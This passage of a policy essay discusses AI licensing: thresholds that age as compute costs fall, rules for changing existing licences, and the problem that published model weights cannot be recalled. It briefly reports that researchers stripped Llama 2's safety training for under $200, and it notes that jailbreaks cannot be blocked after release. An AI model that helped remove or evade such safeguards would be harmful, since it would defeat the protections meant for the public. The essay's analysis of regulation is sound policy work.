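A change plan would have separated the two parts of the first request. The FAA could have agreed in advance to let SpaceX use any control room with specified equipment, and the company would then have needed only to certify the new one. Dropping a safety check should still have needed approval under any sensible plan. When a company combines a harmless change with a doubtful one in the same request, the harmless change has to wait until the doubtful one is reviewed.

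### Rules that age

A licence can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Many terms rely on proxies, which are easy to measure and usually correlate with the risk. If a proxy stops tracking the risk, the rule no longer serves its purpose, which LawAI calls "governance misspecification".

One of its examples is the 1992 US law on home recording. Congress expected people to copy music onto digital tapes and wrote detailed rules for machines that did so. The law's definition of a digital recording left out anything on a computer's hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court held that the law did not cover the player because the player copied files from a computer, and accepted that this reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

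Training compute could go the same way. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. Assume that this continues. The FRONTIER Act requires a review of its thresholds at least every two years, and a change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. In those 30 months the compute needed would halve 3.75 times:

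10²⁶ / 2^3.75 ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations.

A developer could then build a model as capable as today's smallest frontier model with about a fourteenth of the compute, and the bill would not cover it. The review could not fix this, because the bill allows only increases. The estimate is rough because Epoch's range for the halving time was about five to 14 months, and Epoch measured general performance on text, which may not track dangerous skills closely.

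A threshold set in dollars also becomes outdated as prices change. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, according to Broadband Breakfast. If those prices halved, a training run that had cost just over $100 million would cost just over $50 million, and the Act would no longer cover the resulting model, even though it would be just as dangerous.

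LawAI suggests that lawmakers use fewer proxies, review them often, and state the purpose of each rule in the text. It does not conclude that they should avoid all proxies. A speed limit, for example, is much easier for drivers to obey than an instruction to drive safely, and easier for the police to enforce. In the MP3 case, a statement of purpose would have helped the court only a little, because the definition was so specific. Frequent review would have helped more, if someone had also had the power to change the definition.

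How often a regulator should review a threshold is a matter of judgement. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state legislator, criticised a proposal to block state AI laws for three years, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Going by OpenAI's recent release dates, three new releases would have fallen within even the bill's 180-day delay. An AI statute should let the regulator move a threshold in either direction, review it every year, and act sooner if a model below the threshold fails a dangerous-capability test.

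### Changing the terms of an existing licence

A regulator that can update its rules also needs the power to update licences it has already granted. Otherwise a developer with an old licence could keep operating under tests that are no longer adequate for its models. But a developer that spends $20 million meeting a security standard has a fair complaint if the regulator replaces the standard three months later.

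The nuclear regulator also has a backfit rule, under which it may normally impose a new requirement on an existing plant only if the change would substantially increase safety or security and the benefit justifies the cost. It does not have to meet this test when the change is necessary for adequate protection of the public or to bring a plant into line with its licence.

The exception is essential, but officials could easily use it to get around the rule for AI, because they can describe almost any new term as necessary for public safety. Under the cost test, by contrast, a developer could fight every new term by disputing its estimated benefit, because nobody can put a reliable figure on the benefit of preventing a catastrophe that has never happened.

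A simpler set of protections might work better. The regulator would publish the new term with its reasons, give the developer 30 days to comment, and allow a reasonable time to comply. It could change the same term only once a year unless new evidence showed a serious danger. In that case the change would take effect immediately but lapse after 90 days if the regulator had not completed the normal steps. The FRONTIER Act already takes this approach to its thresholds, since changes to them could not apply retroactively.

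Courts may also ask what a developer has a right to keep. The US Constitution requires fair procedure before the government takes away something to which a person is entitled, which can include a licence. Mark and Scher think this requirement poses little danger to an approval scheme, but they advise regulators to state clearly what an AI company is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. A licence could state that the developer has a right to deploy the listed configuration, subject to variation, but no right to keep any particular set of tests.

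### Weights that nobody can recall

All these arrangements depend on the developer still controlling the model. Once a developer has published the weights, it can remove them from its website, but it cannot find or delete the copies other people have made.

Safety training offers little protection after that. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues spent less than $200 to remove the safeguards Meta had trained into a version of Llama 2. Under the EU's one-third test, someone who did this would not count as the provider of a new model, because the retraining uses far too little compute.

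Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for companies, explains that an organisation that runs an open-weight model itself takes over controlling access, monitoring use, adding safeguards and fixing weaknesses. A careful bank may do this well, but a criminal will not, and no condition in the developer's licence can bind him.

Once a model's weights are published, a licence can still sensibly require the developer to keep testing the published version, report what it learns, warn users and offer a repaired version. The developer cannot monitor use, block a new jailbreak, restore an earlier version, obey an order to shut the model down or make anyone install the repair, so a licence that imposed those duties would put it in breach from the first download.

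The regulator therefore has to ask questions before release that it could otherwise leave until later. It should test the weights without their safeguards, and let testers retrain them on dangerous material with the budget a capable attacker might have. It should also allow for better tools, since people will still be running the model years from now with software that does not exist yet, and a safety margin that looks generous at release may be gone in two years.

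A developer could gather some of the evidence by first hosting the model on its own servers for six months. It could repair the problems that users find and then apply to publish the weights. The delay would hurt researchers and small companies, which rely on open models, and like any standstill it would prevent less harm if a foreign developer published something similar first.

The government could also put conditions on companies that run open models for others, which Cooley calls managed inference providers. These companies know their customers and can switch a model off. Such conditions would make a dangerous model harder to use for people without their own hardware, but would not affect people who have the hardware to run it themselves.

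Current US arrangements leave this gap open. Cooley cites reports that the White House's voluntary guidelines for reviewing frontier models do not apply to open-weight models. Officials may have had good reasons for this exemption, such as encouraging American companies to publish, but it covers models that developers cannot correct after release.
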